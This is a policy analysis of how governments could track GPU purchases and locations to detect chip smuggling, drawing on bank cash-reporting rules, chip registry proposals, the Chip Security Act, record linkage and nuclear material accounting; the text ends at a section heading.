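GAO counted about 167 million currency transaction reports from fiscal 2014 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies had opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's online portal by the end of that period. Several agencies also copy the reports into their own systems. Counting both routes, agencies opened less than 3% of the ten years' reports in fiscal 2023 alone. The share opened at least once by either route over the ten years must be higher than 5.4%, but nobody has measured it.

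Investigators don't necessarily use every report that is opened, since some users download thousands at a time. They can also read a report's main details in the search results without opening it. The percentages are therefore only a rough guide, though it is very unlikely that better data would change 5% to 50%.

Agencies value the reports more than these numbers suggest. In GAO's survey, an estimated 91% called them important to investigations or prosecutions. The IRS says the main subject appeared in a currency transaction report in 66.8% of the criminal investigations it opened in fiscal 2025, and in a suspicious activity report in 79.7%. Investigators mostly use the reports to look up people they already suspect. From 2020 to 2022, only about 35 IRS cases a year began with a currency transaction report, roughly one for every 590,000 filed.

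FinCEN's figures imply that a report costs about $3.40 to file. Several banks and credit unions gave GAO estimates of $10 to $81, which are higher because managers and compliance staff check the forms before they go out. At 20.5 million reports a year, the total is about $70 million using FinCEN's figures and $205 million to $1.7 billion using the institutions' estimates. The institutions want a higher reporting threshold, so they have a reason to choose expensive examples, but FinCEN's estimate of eight minutes per report seems to leave out most of the checking.

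GAO recommended cutting the number of unused reports, for instance by raising the threshold, and found that a $20,000 threshold would have cut filings by 65% in fiscal 2023. The IRS objected that this would damage its investigations, saying that the reports its investigators use have a median of about $12,000 to $12,500. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because 65% of all reports are for $20,000 or less, so even a random sample would have a low median.

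The threshold was still $10,000 in September 2026, although many people in Washington wanted to raise it. The *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, a bill before Congress, would raise it to $30,000, and a committee sent the bill to the full House in March. In April FinCEN proposed new rules for banks' compliance programmes but left the threshold alone. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) published a letter in June whose signatories were "deeply disappointed" by the omission. According to MLex, FinCEN's director told the House in July that senior Treasury officials were discussing the thresholds, but *Treasury’s 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026), a summary by the law firm Debevoise, found no change to them on that month's rulemaking agenda. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent,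 was considering higher thresholds that took into account how long a bank had known a customer.

FinCEN has lowered the threshold in a few places. In March 2025 it ordered money services businesses in certain areas near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200, and that September it raised the threshold to $1,000 (Orrick, *FinCEN updates its money reporting requirement min. from $200 to $1K*, 2025). A year later another order covered transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 in parts of Texas and New Mexico (Blankenship, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*, 2026). A government could do the same for graphics cards by setting a low threshold for a few months in a city where it suspects smugglers are buying them.

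### Cash at the computer shop

Ordinary American businesses already have a similar duty. A shop that receives more than $10,000 in cash in one sale, or in several related ones, must send the government Form 8300 within 15 days. Sales to the same customer count as related if they happen within 24 hours of each other, or if the shop knows or has reason to know that they are connected. The shop must also send the customer a notice by the end of the following January.

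The form would be a very good record of a GPU sale, because it gives the government details of both the people and the goods in one document. It has spaces for the payer's name, address, date of birth, occupation and taxpayer number, and for the same details of anyone the payer was acting for. The shop also describes the goods and is instructed to give a serial or registration number.

The cheapest new RTX 5090 in the 2026 price survey cost $3,999. Three cards at that price come to $11,997, which the shop has to report if the customer pays in cash. At the launch price of $1,999, it would take six cards to reach the threshold, ignoring sales tax. The price rise has therefore halved the number of cards that triggers a report.

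But few large buyers pay in cash. Payments by bank card or transfer don't count as cash, and a company buying a $280,000 server will almost certainly use a transfer. A cashier's cheque for $10,000 or less can count as cash when a shop sells a single consumer item for more than $10,000, such as a gaming PC, but probably not when it sells three cards for $3,999 each. The money that prosecutors describe in the Janford case came by wire, so Form 8300 would not have covered it. Only 11.5% of the IRS's new investigations in fiscal 2025 had a main subject who appeared in a Form 8300, a far smaller share than for either kind of bank report.

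When a shop takes $12,000 in cash for three cards and deposits the money, its bank may also file a report. That report names the shop and whoever carried the cash to the bank, but not the person who bought the cards.

### What to count, and for how long

A report on bulk GPU purchases would need to cover every form of payment and have a unit to count. Dollars work for cash because a dollar is the same at every bank, but graphics cards vary widely. The table compares three purchases, using approximate prices and measuring computing power by the total processing performance (TPP) figure from the export rules.

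| Purchase | Cards | Memory (GB) | Computing power (TPP) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten GT 710s | 10 | 20 | 120 | $430 |
| Four RTX 5090s | 4 | 128 | 26,800 | $16,000 |
| One H200 | 1 | 141 | 15,800 | $30,000 |

A rule that counted cards would treat ten nearly useless GT 710s as the biggest purchase. The H200 ranks first by price and by memory, while the four gaming cards rank first by computing power. Price is the easiest measure for a shop to apply, but it changes with shortages and discounts. Computing power is probably the best choice, because exporters already have to know it and a till could look it up from the product code. A regulator might also ignore cards with less than a certain amount of memory, since a large model has to fit on the cards that run it.

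A fixed limit on computing power would still go out of date. Reaching a threshold of 40,000 takes eight RTX 4090s but only six RTX 5090s, and faster cards would reduce the number further. Inflation has similarly lowered the real value of the $10,000 threshold for cash reports. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that $10,000 could buy two Corvettes when Treasury chose that figure. The House bill would update the bank threshold every five years, but a GPU threshold would need more frequent revision.

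The period matters more for graphics cards than for cash. Banks add up a single day, but somebody collecting cards can wait. If sellers report any customer who reaches a threshold of T cards within a set period, and each seller counts only its own sales, then:

most cards a buyer can collect in a year without a report = (T − 1) × number of sellers × periods in a year

If the threshold is eight cards a month at each seller, a buyer who uses four sellers could collect 7 × 4 × 12 = 336 cards a year without reaching it. If each seller counted purchases over a whole year, the buyer could collect 28, and if the four sellers also combined their records, only seven. But a longer period also catches more ordinary customers, such as a design firm that replaces one workstation a month.

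Adding up purchases also requires identifying people long before they reach the threshold. Some banks that GAO interviewed take the details of anyone who makes a cash transaction of $500 or more, and others do so for every transaction, in case later ones bring the day's total above $10,000. A computer shop would likewise have to ask for identification when it sold the first card. Banks want relief from this work, and a witness told the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in May that the government should drop the adding-up requirement. If a rule for GPUs had no such requirement, a buyer could avoid it by splitting an order into smaller purchases.

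A buyer could also use several companies. Recognizing them as one customer requires knowing that they share an owner, which has become harder in the United States. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced in August that American companies would no longer have to tell FinCEN who owns them, and that FinCEN would delete what American owners had already reported. Officials would have to link companies by other clues, such as a shared address or bank account.

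Resellers need an exemption, or most reports would cover stock moving between warehouses. But some resellers may themselves be smugglers, as prosecutors say EarthMade's owner was. So the exemption should apply only to resellers that report their own large sales, and the government would need to check occasionally that they do. The exemption should also be easy to use, since banks have filed millions of pointless reports when claiming an exemption took more work than filing.

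Making it an offence to split GPU purchases would be a mistake, at least at first, because a laboratory that needs eight RTX 5090s while shops are rationing them may have to buy them from eight shops. Officials could record split purchases and ask buyers about them without punishing anyone.

### Eighteen real cases among 4,000 flags

Suppose sellers report 200,000 large GPU purchases a year. At the highest cost that any bank gave GAO, $81 a report, this would cost about $16 million. Suppose also that 20 of the purchases are of real concern, because the buyer is a smuggler or is secretly assembling a large system. Officials run each report through a sales check, which looks for things like a newly formed company or an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business. It flags 90% of the 20 and 2% of the rest:

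real cases flagged = 20 × 0.90 = 18

innocent purchases flagged = 199,980 × 0.02 ≈ 4,000

Only about one flag in 223 is a real case, even though the check sounds accurate, because innocent purchases outnumber real cases by 10,000 to one. A small error rate among the innocent purchases therefore produces far more flags than a high detection rate among the real cases.

If an official needed one working day for each flag, a team of 18 could get through them in a year, which a government could easily afford. The bigger problems are that about 4,000 universities, start-ups and animation studios would have to explain their purchases each year, and that officials who clear more than 200 innocent buyers for every guilty one are likely to start clearing them too quickly.

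The figure of 20 is only an assumption. If there were 200 purchases of concern, the check would flag 180 of them, and about one flag in 23 would be correct. If there were none, it would still produce 4,000 flags. The number of flags is therefore almost no help in estimating how much smuggling there is.

A separate source of information can greatly improve these odds. Suppose officials also run a customs check, which looks for exports of computer parts by anyone at the buyer's address. It flags 80% of the purchases of concern and 5% of the rest. The table shows the results of combining it with the sales check.

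| Officials investigate purchases flagged by | Real cases (of 20) | Innocent purchases | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales check only | 18 | 4,000 | 0.4% |
| Customs check only | 16 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Either check | 19.6 | 13,800 | 0.1% |
| Both checks, if their errors are unrelated | 14.4 | 200 | 6.7% |
| Both checks, if the customs check wrongly flags half of the sales check's false alarms | 14.4 | 2,000 | 0.7% |

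Requiring both flags cuts the number of innocent purchases flagged from 4,000 to 200 and raises the share of real cases to about one in 15, but officials miss five or six of the 20 real cases instead of two. They could keep the remaining sales flags on file and return to them if other evidence turned up.

Investigators already use bank reports in a similar way. Department of Homeland Security officials told GAO that currency transaction reports mostly support information from suspicious activity reports and may be of little use without it. For GPUs, bank records could be the separate source, since they would show payments like those EarthMade allegedly received from shipping companies.

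The last row of the table shows why the two checks must not be prone to the same mistakes. A small firm that exports refurbished office computers could trigger the sales check because its orders look odd, and the customs check because it ships computer parts. Evidence that clears a buyer can have the same problem. Someone who lies on an end-use statement will probably tell the reseller and the freight forwarder the same story, so three documents that agree may all depend on one person's word.

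## Proposals to register chips or report their transfer

Since 2023, researchers and legislators have proposed ways to track chips after their first sale. Some proposals would have sellers and owners report every transfer to a central registry, while others would have the chip itself or an inspector confirm its location. Nearly all of them cover data-centre chips but not gaming cards. They are also hard to apply to hardware that people already own.

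### Lists of chip owners

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) described how governments could check whether anyone had broken a rule on large AI training runs. Each chip's built-in software would occasionally save a copy of part of the model in its memory. The owner would keep a record of every training run, and inspectors would pick chips at random and check that the saved copies matched a declared run.

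But inspectors can only sample chips they know about. A company that owns 10,000 chips and declares 9,000 could use the other 1,000 without inspection. Shavit's plan therefore includes a directory of chip owners, built by tracking chips from the factory. Sellers would have to report who received each chip. Owners would also have to report any later sale, because a list of first buyers goes out of date as chips are resold.

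Shavit excludes gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 because they have slower links to one another. Enforcing rules on people's own computers would also require surveillance that the paper calls "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Many data-centre chips sold before 2023 lack the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to find these chips. A training run small enough to fit on unmonitored hardware could therefore escape the system. The amount of unmonitored hardware has grown enormously since 2023. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in one quarter of 2026 was $107.6 billion, equivalent to about two million chips at an assumed $50,000 each.

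*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists an international registry of AI chips among twelve policy options. Chip makers, sellers and resellers would report transfers so that governments could see how much computing power each country and company held. The paper's 19 authors disagree about which of the options, if any, would be desirable.

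The registry would cover high-end data-centre chips. To protect privacy, it could be limited to certain chips or to large volumes, and the paper recommends exempting small-scale computing from such controls. If the registry covered only certain models, a reseller might have to report every H200 sale but no RTX 5090 sales. If it covered only customers with more than, say, 50 chips, sellers would still have to report small sales so that officials could detect orders split to stay under the threshold, which would undo much of the privacy protection.

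How long a registry stays accurate depends on how many owners report resales. If a share s of chips changes hands each year and owners report a share p of those sales, then roughly:

share of chips with the right owner after t years = (1 − s × (1 − p))^t

At a 10% resale rate, with owners reporting 70% of resales, the registry would be right for 91% of chips after three years, compared with 73% for a list of first buyers. Companies with audited accounts might report 70% of their resales of expensive servers. If private sellers of gaming cards reported only 5% of their sales, the registry would be right for 74% of those cards, hardly better than with no reporting.

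### Handovers and clusters

Proposals from 2025 for verifying AI agreements also include a chain of custody, a procedure that investigators have long used for evidence. The sender and the recipient both confirm each transfer. If a distributor reports sending 600 chips to customers who report receiving 590, officials know that ten are missing and which deliveries to check. Tamper-evident seals can protect the chips in transit.

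A chain of custody would require more work from sellers than a registry, because they would have to scan each unit at every handover, which many distributors and shops don't do today. It would be practical for $280,000 servers, but much less so for gaming cards. It also couldn't show where chips already in use had been, so inspectors would first have to count those chips and start a new record from the date of the count.

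A second confirmation helps only if the two parties have different interests. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the buyer's executives and some of the seller's people worked together, so both sides would have confirmed the same false story. Checking the electronic code inside each GPU would at least make it harder to pass off an imitation server by moving a sticker onto it.

In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would register clusters, or groups of connected chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors can monitor. Two standard eight-GPU servers reach that limit exactly, so the treaty would affect many university departments and small companies as well as the big AI developers.

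The draft treaty would require governments to find and register clusters that are already running. Gaming cards are a borderline case because the draft targets specialised AI chips. If the treaty covered them and the parties measured them by total processing performance (TPP), about 48 RTX 4090s or 38 RTX 5090s would equal 16 H100s.

A seller knows what it delivered but not what the customer has connected. Even if governments combined several resellers' files and found that a laboratory had bought three servers, they would still have to ask the laboratory whether it had linked them. Sites below the limit could also train a model together over the internet and exceed a threshold on total training compute.

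### A yearly allowance across all sellers

The United States came close to using a limit of this kind in its export rules. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips going to most of the world, with an exception for small orders. A buyer could have received up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. Companies headquartered in China and other embargoed countries could not have used the exception.

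The allowance covered everything a buyer received in a calendar year, whoever sold it. Suppose a company in Chile ordered 700 H100s from each of three distributors. Each order would be below the 1,700 allowance, but the third would bring the total to 2,100. Each distributor would have had to rely on the buyer's certification that it was still within its limit, and the government could have checked this only by adding up the shipments from all the sellers.

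Because the limit applied per calendar year, a buyer could also have taken 1,700 chips in December and another 1,700 in January, and somebody who controlled several companies might have claimed an allowance for each. But the basic design was sound, because it limited each buyer and used a unit that accounts for differences between chips. Chips delivered before the rule didn't count towards the allowance, and exports of high-end gaming cards probably needed it less because those cards had their own exception.

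This was never tested, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a bill that could give the US government its own record of exported chips. The version Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require that every controlled chip have a location-verification mechanism before it is exported. Licence holders would have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or showed signs of tampering.

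A committee approved the House version by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Chow (2026) reported in the *South China Morning Post* that by July 2026 there was a move to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains.

Representative Bill Huizenga had offered a much longer text in June, U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It gives the Commerce Department a year to introduce the requirement and lets it accept several kinds of evidence:

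- regular audits or inventories at the user's site
- regular statements from a US-headquartered company, or another that the department considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
- signals between the chip and a trusted server that show roughly where the chip is

The department could also accept other methods, but the text does not direct it to require hardware changes or a "kill switch" that could disable a chip remotely.

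A short passage on enforcement would affect sellers most. It would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of covered products, including each one's location and current user. To compile it, the department could demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or exporting a product going abroad. The 2025 version required only holders of licences and other export authorisations to provide this information. The June text would also let officials question distributors and resellers, so the record could resemble Shavit's directory.

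Records kept under the amendment would include very few of the small sites in this report. The amendment excludes products that aren't designed or marketed for data centres, which rules out most gaming and workstation cards. It also excludes every chip in the United States, so an office in Ohio with eight H200s would not appear, though a similar office in Brazil probably would if it bought the server after the rules took effect.

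The requirement might also cover some chips that are already abroad, because it applies when someone exports a product, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A server that left the United States in 2024 and stays with the same company would not need a security mechanism, but it might need one if the company sold it. A separate power lets the department verify the location of products that someone "has" exported, which could be read to include older ones. The department would still need to know where to start looking, and the seller's records may be the only clue.

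The bill advanced in early December 2026, when Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills in the defence package, and that Scott's approval was the last one needed. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final package, so the bill was not yet law and the sellers' duties could still change.

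### Can the chips report where they are?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". This objection is hard to apply to site audits, which NVIDIA and others already carry out, but it is stronger for location signals, especially if the chip's owner wants to defeat them.

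NVIDIA seems to have been more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who used to design chips, said company representatives had answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) takes this account from an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. Foster acknowledged NVIDIA never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for confirmation.

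Foster has an interest in showing that the bill is practical, but other evidence supports the claim. Independent experts told Reuters that the technology was readily available and that NVIDIA's chips already contained much of it. NVIDIA had earlier said that it could not track its products after sale, according to ActuIA's *Foster Bill*. In 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers prove which chips they have and where those chips are. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs would have to use Fleet Intelligence (Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

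NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by then. This is still a small part of the market, since one customer, Megaspeed, had imported 136,000 by November 2025. The new rule requires companies that rent out GPUs to install the tool, so an engineering firm that uses its own server would not have to. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, expected the rule to affect NVIDIA's resellers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Resellers there may have to explain it to their customers.

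A customer who cooperates can show where a chip is quite easily. The harder case is a customer who lies, and here the most promising method measures how long a chip takes to answer a server at a known place. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary in favour of the bill, notes that developers have demonstrated this on H100s. Since no signal travels faster than light, the reply sets a limit on the distance:

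greatest possible distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × speed of light

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and a dishonest owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than that. If a server in Singapore gets a reply 5 milliseconds after contacting a chip, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. It can't be in Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, which is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, because the round trip would take at least 13 milliseconds.

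A slow reply proves much less, because the network may have been busy. The method also depends on the key inside the chip staying secret, since a thief who copied it could answer from another machine near the server. A chip that is switched off or disconnected sends no reply. If 1% of 100,000 chips were offline for ordinary reasons on a given day, officials would have 1,000 missing replies, few of them from smuggled chips. The June text allows for this by giving companies reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before they report a failure.

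Six companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology have backed the bill and say it would make American chip companies more competitive, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, which quotes NBC News. These companies know the subject well but might win business from such a law. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect.

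### Registry, location check or sales report?

A registry shows who is supposed to own a chip, a location check shows roughly where it is, and a report of a large sale shows who bought it and perhaps where the seller delivered it. The ratings in this table are judgements based on the designs and cases above, since no government has run all three for GPUs.

| | Registry of owners | Location check | Reports of large sales |
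|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low per chip for bulk orders, high if it includes every gaming card | Low per check once the software exists, plus staff to follow up missing replies | Moderate, mostly sellers' time |
| Time before it is useful | Years, while owners declare existing chips | At least a year under the June text | Months, since sellers already have most of the data |
| Delay once it is running | Until someone reports a transfer | Minutes to days | Days or weeks after a sale |
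| Chips already sold | Only if their owners declare them | Only if they can run the software and their owners install it | Partly, if sellers also search their old files |
| Resistance to lies | Weak without inspections | Strong on location, weak on who is using the chip | Weak, because the buyer supplies the name and purpose |

The cost of a registry depends mostly on whether it includes gaming cards. Manufacturers shipped about 45 million graphics cards in 2025. If each record cost $3.40, the amount FinCEN's figures imply for a bank's cash report, recording every card's first owner would cost about $150 million a year. At $81 per record, the figure one financial institution gave, it would cost $3.6 billion. The lower estimate is more realistic because a shop's till could record much of the information automatically, but it excludes resales and the cost of checking entries. Data-centre chips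 would need fewer reports per chip, since one electronic file could list thousands of units going to a single customer.

A location check is the best protection against the lies that prosecutors allege in the export cases, because a forged end-use statement can't make a server in Shanghai respond as quickly as one in Singapore. But the check doesn't show whether a chip in Singapore belongs to the company on the invoice or whether that company rents it to someone else. Sales records can help identify the owner. Officials could also use them to decide which chips should be responding, and treat a long failure to respond as a reason to visit.

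The leading proposals would give a government neither a registry nor a location signal for gaming cards and small workstations. For example, an RTX 4090 that a design studio bought in 2023 would be outside Shavit's directory, the Chip Security Act and probably the draft treaty. The distributor and the reseller may still have the invoices, but under the usual five- or six-year retention periods they could delete them from 2028 or 2029.

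## Joining the records: a worked test and its legal limits

Registries and location checks would leave out most gaming cards and small workstations, so a government that wanted to find those would have to start from invoices. Suppose one country asks every distributor, system integrator, reseller and shop for the last five years of sales files and tries to work out from them where the GPUs ended up. The files contain no chip identifiers. Any quantity in this example without a named source is an assumption.

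### From 1.93 million sales to 950,000 cards

Sellers describe the same card in different ways. A shop may use the number under the barcode, a distributor its own stock code, and an integrator only a line such as "4 x RTX PRO 6000" in a specification. The government's analysts need a table that converts each code or description into a GPU model and a number of cards. They can build most of it from manufacturers' catalogues, and need to look up each entry only once. Product names can still mislead them, because NVIDIA also sells a laptop chip called the RTX 4090, which is smaller and much slower than the one on the desktop card.

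Next they remove sales between sellers, so that each card counts once. To keep the sums simple, sellers in this example hold the same amount of stock at the end as at the start.

| Seller | Sold to other sellers | Exported | Sold to users in the country | Total in the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributors | 900,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 980,000 |
| System integrators | 50,000 | 0 | 150,000 | 200,000 |
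| Resellers | 0 | 0 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Shops | 0 | 0 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Total | 950,000 | 30,000 | 950,000 | 1,930,000 |

Analysts would separate these columns by checking each buyer's name against a list of sellers. The check fails for a firm that is both a seller and a user. If an integrator keeps 40 cards for its own rendering machines, analysts would mistake them for trade stock and leave them off the map. If a trader is missing from the list, they would mistake its stock for cards in use. This second error is more conspicuous, because 500 cards passing through a small warehouse would look like one of the largest sites in the country. Comparing each firm's purchases with its sales and stock would expose many of these cases.

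### Is Garage Rex one buyer or two?

A company that bought four cards from a reseller and four from an online shop should appear on the map once, with eight cards. The two sellers have no customer number in common, so analysts must compare names and addresses. This process, called record linkage, can produce false matches, which join records of different buyers, and missed matches, which leave one buyer's records separate.

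In a paper on a system they built at IBM, Gschwind, Miksovic and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Record Linkage for Company Entities*, give the example of three different companies called Garage Rex AG, Garage Rex GmbH and Garage Rey AG. (AG and GmbH are legal forms, like plc and Ltd.) A common way to compare names is to count the letters one would have to delete or insert to turn one into the other:

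similarity = 1 − changes ÷ combined length of the two names

Turning Rex into Rey takes two changes in 26 characters, which gives a score of 0.92. Turning AG into GmbH takes four in 28, which gives 0.86. An analyst who links every pair above 0.85 would join Garage Rex AG to both of the others. If each company had bought four cards, the map would show a single site with 12. Raising the cut-off to 0.95 would avoid this. But the German name "Dürr" and its alternative spelling "Duerr" score only 0.66, so even a cut-off of 0.85 would not link them. A firm that had bought four cards under each spelling would look like two firms, and lowering the cut-off enough to join them would create more false matches.

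Addresses settle many such cases. For the rest, *Privacy and Confidentiality in an e-Commerce World* describes the usual solution of setting two cut-offs. The computer links pairs above the higher one and rejects pairs below the lower one, and a person reviews those in between.

Researchers measure the two errors separately. Recall is the share of true matches that a method finds, and precision is the share of its links that are correct. The table compares IBM's system with exact name matching on two sets of company records.

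| Records | Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM accounting data | Identical names | 28% | 100% |
| IBM accounting data | IBM's system | 89% | 89% |
| Swiss companies | Identical names | 57% | 100% |
| Swiss companies | IBM's system | 91% | 65% |

Precision was low for the Swiss companies partly because 114 of them had no counterpart in the other database, and the system searched for one anyway. Matching sellers' files would probably give results closer to the Swiss test, since most customers of one computer shop never buy from the next. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) likewise found that one standard method produced many more false matches when the files had few records in common.

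Suppose two resellers have 10,000 business customers each, and 1,000 customers buy from both. At the Swiss error rates, the system would find 910 of the shared customers and produce 490 false matches.

*Beyond Traditional Algorithms* (2025) reports better results, with standard methods more than 92% accurate on Portuguese company names that included abbreviations and misspellings. But that test used an open, well-kept company register, which many countries lack. Language models have also improved enormously since the IBM test and could now review doubtful pairs cheaply. The best remedy is probably for resellers to include business customers' VAT numbers, which they often have, in their files. Analysts could then match companies almost exactly, though this wouldn't help with private buyers, who have no VAT number.

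### Companies that share only an owner

Two companies with different names and tax numbers may belong to the same group. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, tested how well software can find these links, using 6.6 million US government contract records in which suppliers state their ultimate owners.

When parent and subsidiary had the same name, the main method found every link. When the names differed but shared a distinctive word, it found 49.9%. When they shared none, it found 4.2%, and no other method did better than 4.7%. Almost a quarter of the true links were of this kind. For instance, the aerospace group HEICO owns Blue Aerospace, but nobody could work that out from the names. Addresses helped little, because most parent companies had not won contracts themselves and so had no address in the data.

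These links were mostly real. Gupta checked a sample against the lists of subsidiaries that American companies file with the financial regulator and confirmed 64.2% of the links between names with nothing in common. When he paired subsidiaries with the wrong parents, the rate fell to 0.16%. Official ownership data also contain errors. Two versions of the same government register listed exactly the same parent for only 64.9% of 248 suppliers, and one entry listed an Australian subsidiary as the ultimate owner of the defence company Raytheon.

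The methods in this test could use only the contract records. An AI system that could look up company filings, which is close to what Gupta recommends, would probably find many more of the links. It would still have difficulty with a front company whose owner appears in no filing.

How much this matters depends on what the map is for. Analysts need only the address to find a room with eight cards in it, but they need the ownership links to find out whether one group controls 400 cards in 50 such rooms.

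### Computing power, resale and scrap

With buyers sorted out, analysts can convert cards into computing power using total processing performance (TPP), the measure in the US export rules. A laboratory with six RTX 4090s and two H200s has:

6 × 5,300 + 2 × 15,800 = 63,400

The six gaming cards supply half of that total. But the figure assumes that all eight can work together, which invoices don't show.

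The last step corrects for age. Resale within the country changes a card's owner but not the national total, while scrapping reduces the total. If owners scrap 4% of their cards each year, about 10% of the cards sold over five years of steady sales will be gone, leaving 855,000 of the 950,000 in use. Analysts can reduce each town's total by 10%, but they can't tell which entries to delete.

### How much of the map would be right

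The table follows the 950,000 cards through four conditions that must all hold for the map to show the right current holder. Each percentage applies only to the cards that met the conditions above it.

| Condition | Assumed share | Cards left |
|---|---|---|
| The file gives the right model and quantity | 99% | 940,500 |
| The seller has the buyer's name and address | 60% | 564,300 |
| Analysts link the record to the right buyer | 90% | 507,870 |
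| That buyer still has the card and uses it | 70% | 355,509 |

The map would therefore show the correct holder for about 37% of the cards. The 60% would be about right if sellers had names for all 350,000 business sales and for 220,000 of the 600,000 shop sales. The 90% is close to IBM's result on accounting data. The 70% is based on the earlier estimate that, at a 10% yearly resale rate, 78% of cards in a five-year list are still with their first buyer. It also assumes that a tenth of cards have been scrapped.

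About 564,000 entries would have a name and address, and 63% of those would be correct.

Better sales records would help more than better software for linking them. Perfect linkage would raise the share of correct holders from 37% to 42%. If sellers instead collected names for 80% of sales, the share would rise to 50%.

A government could also ignore small purchases. Suppose 3,000 buyers each bought at least eight cards, 60,000 cards in total, mostly from business resellers that recorded a name, an address and a tax number. If the four shares for these buyers are 99%, 95%, 95% and 80%, the map is right for 71% of their cards, almost twice the overall figure. Officials could then send all 3,000 buyers a questionnaire asking which cards they still have, which would correct many of the remaining errors. Surveying several hundred thousand owners of one or two cards would cost far more and locate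 little computing power.

In some markets, a size limit excludes very little of the spending. In Gupta's contract data, the largest 1% of links between subsidiaries and parents accounted for 77.4% of spending. Graphics cards are spread far more widely. In this example, the large buyers have only 6% of the cards, but they have about 21% of the computing power if their cards are on average four times as powerful as everyone else's.

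A size limit also depends on analysts joining orders that a buyer has split. They could usually do this for an honest company that gives the same tax number each time, but probably not for two front companies with unrelated names, so the map would be least reliable for buyers who were trying to hide.

### Comparing the books with a count

So far, every check has compared one record with another. Nuclear inspectors go further and compare records with what is physically there, using a method called material balance accounting. The safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, defines "material unaccounted for" as the difference between the books and a physical count:

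unaccounted for = opening count + additions − removals − closing count

If a distributor's books show 8,000 cards in stock and staff count 7,990, ten are unaccounted for. The IAEA says the gap should be zero for separate items like these, and that inspectors should investigate any gap, which may be a bookkeeping mistake.

Inspectors can't expect a gap of zero at a plant that processes nuclear material as a powder or liquid, because every measurement is slightly off. They therefore judge the gap against the expected error. The IAEA's standard values for this error are 0.2% for uranium enrichment and 1% for plutonium reprocessing. At a plant that processed 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, 1% would be 80 kilograms, ten times the 8 kilograms that the agency treats as potentially enough for a bomb.

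Small percentages cause the same difficulty with graphics cards. Manufacturers shipped 12.5 million in the second quarter of 2026, so a 2% gap in the records would be 250,000 cards. That many RTX 4090s would make 110 collections of the size at which the November 2026 export rule begins to require licences for some data centres.

Although each card is a separate item, a whole country behaves more like the reprocessing plant, because nobody records when owners throw cards away. Suppose the books suggest that a country has 4 million cards in use, with a standard error of 400,000, mostly because of scrapping. Officials survey a random sample of homes and offices and estimate 3.9 million, with a standard error of 100,000. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is:

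√(400,000² + 100,000²) ≈ 412,000

The gap of 100,000 is well within that. The IAEA usually accepts a false alarm rate of around 1%. By that standard, officials should suspect missing cards only if the survey finds about 960,000 fewer cards than the books show. Several hundred thousand cards could leave the country without officials being able to tell from the balance.

The method works much better for a single large owner or seller. The IAEA already matches shipments that one country reports with receipts that another reports. An analyst could match a distributor's sales file with a reseller's purchase file in the same way, without serial numbers.

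Visits to users would be less reliable without identifiers. If inspectors could only count RTX 5090s, a company with two offices could show them the same eight cards in each. The IAEA faces the same trick, which it calls "borrowing", and sometimes inspects several sites at once to prevent it. Two proposals for checking AI agreements depend on telling individual chips apart. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would have inspectors use each chip's unique identifier when they count, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the owners and locations of random samples of chips.

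### Who may see all the files

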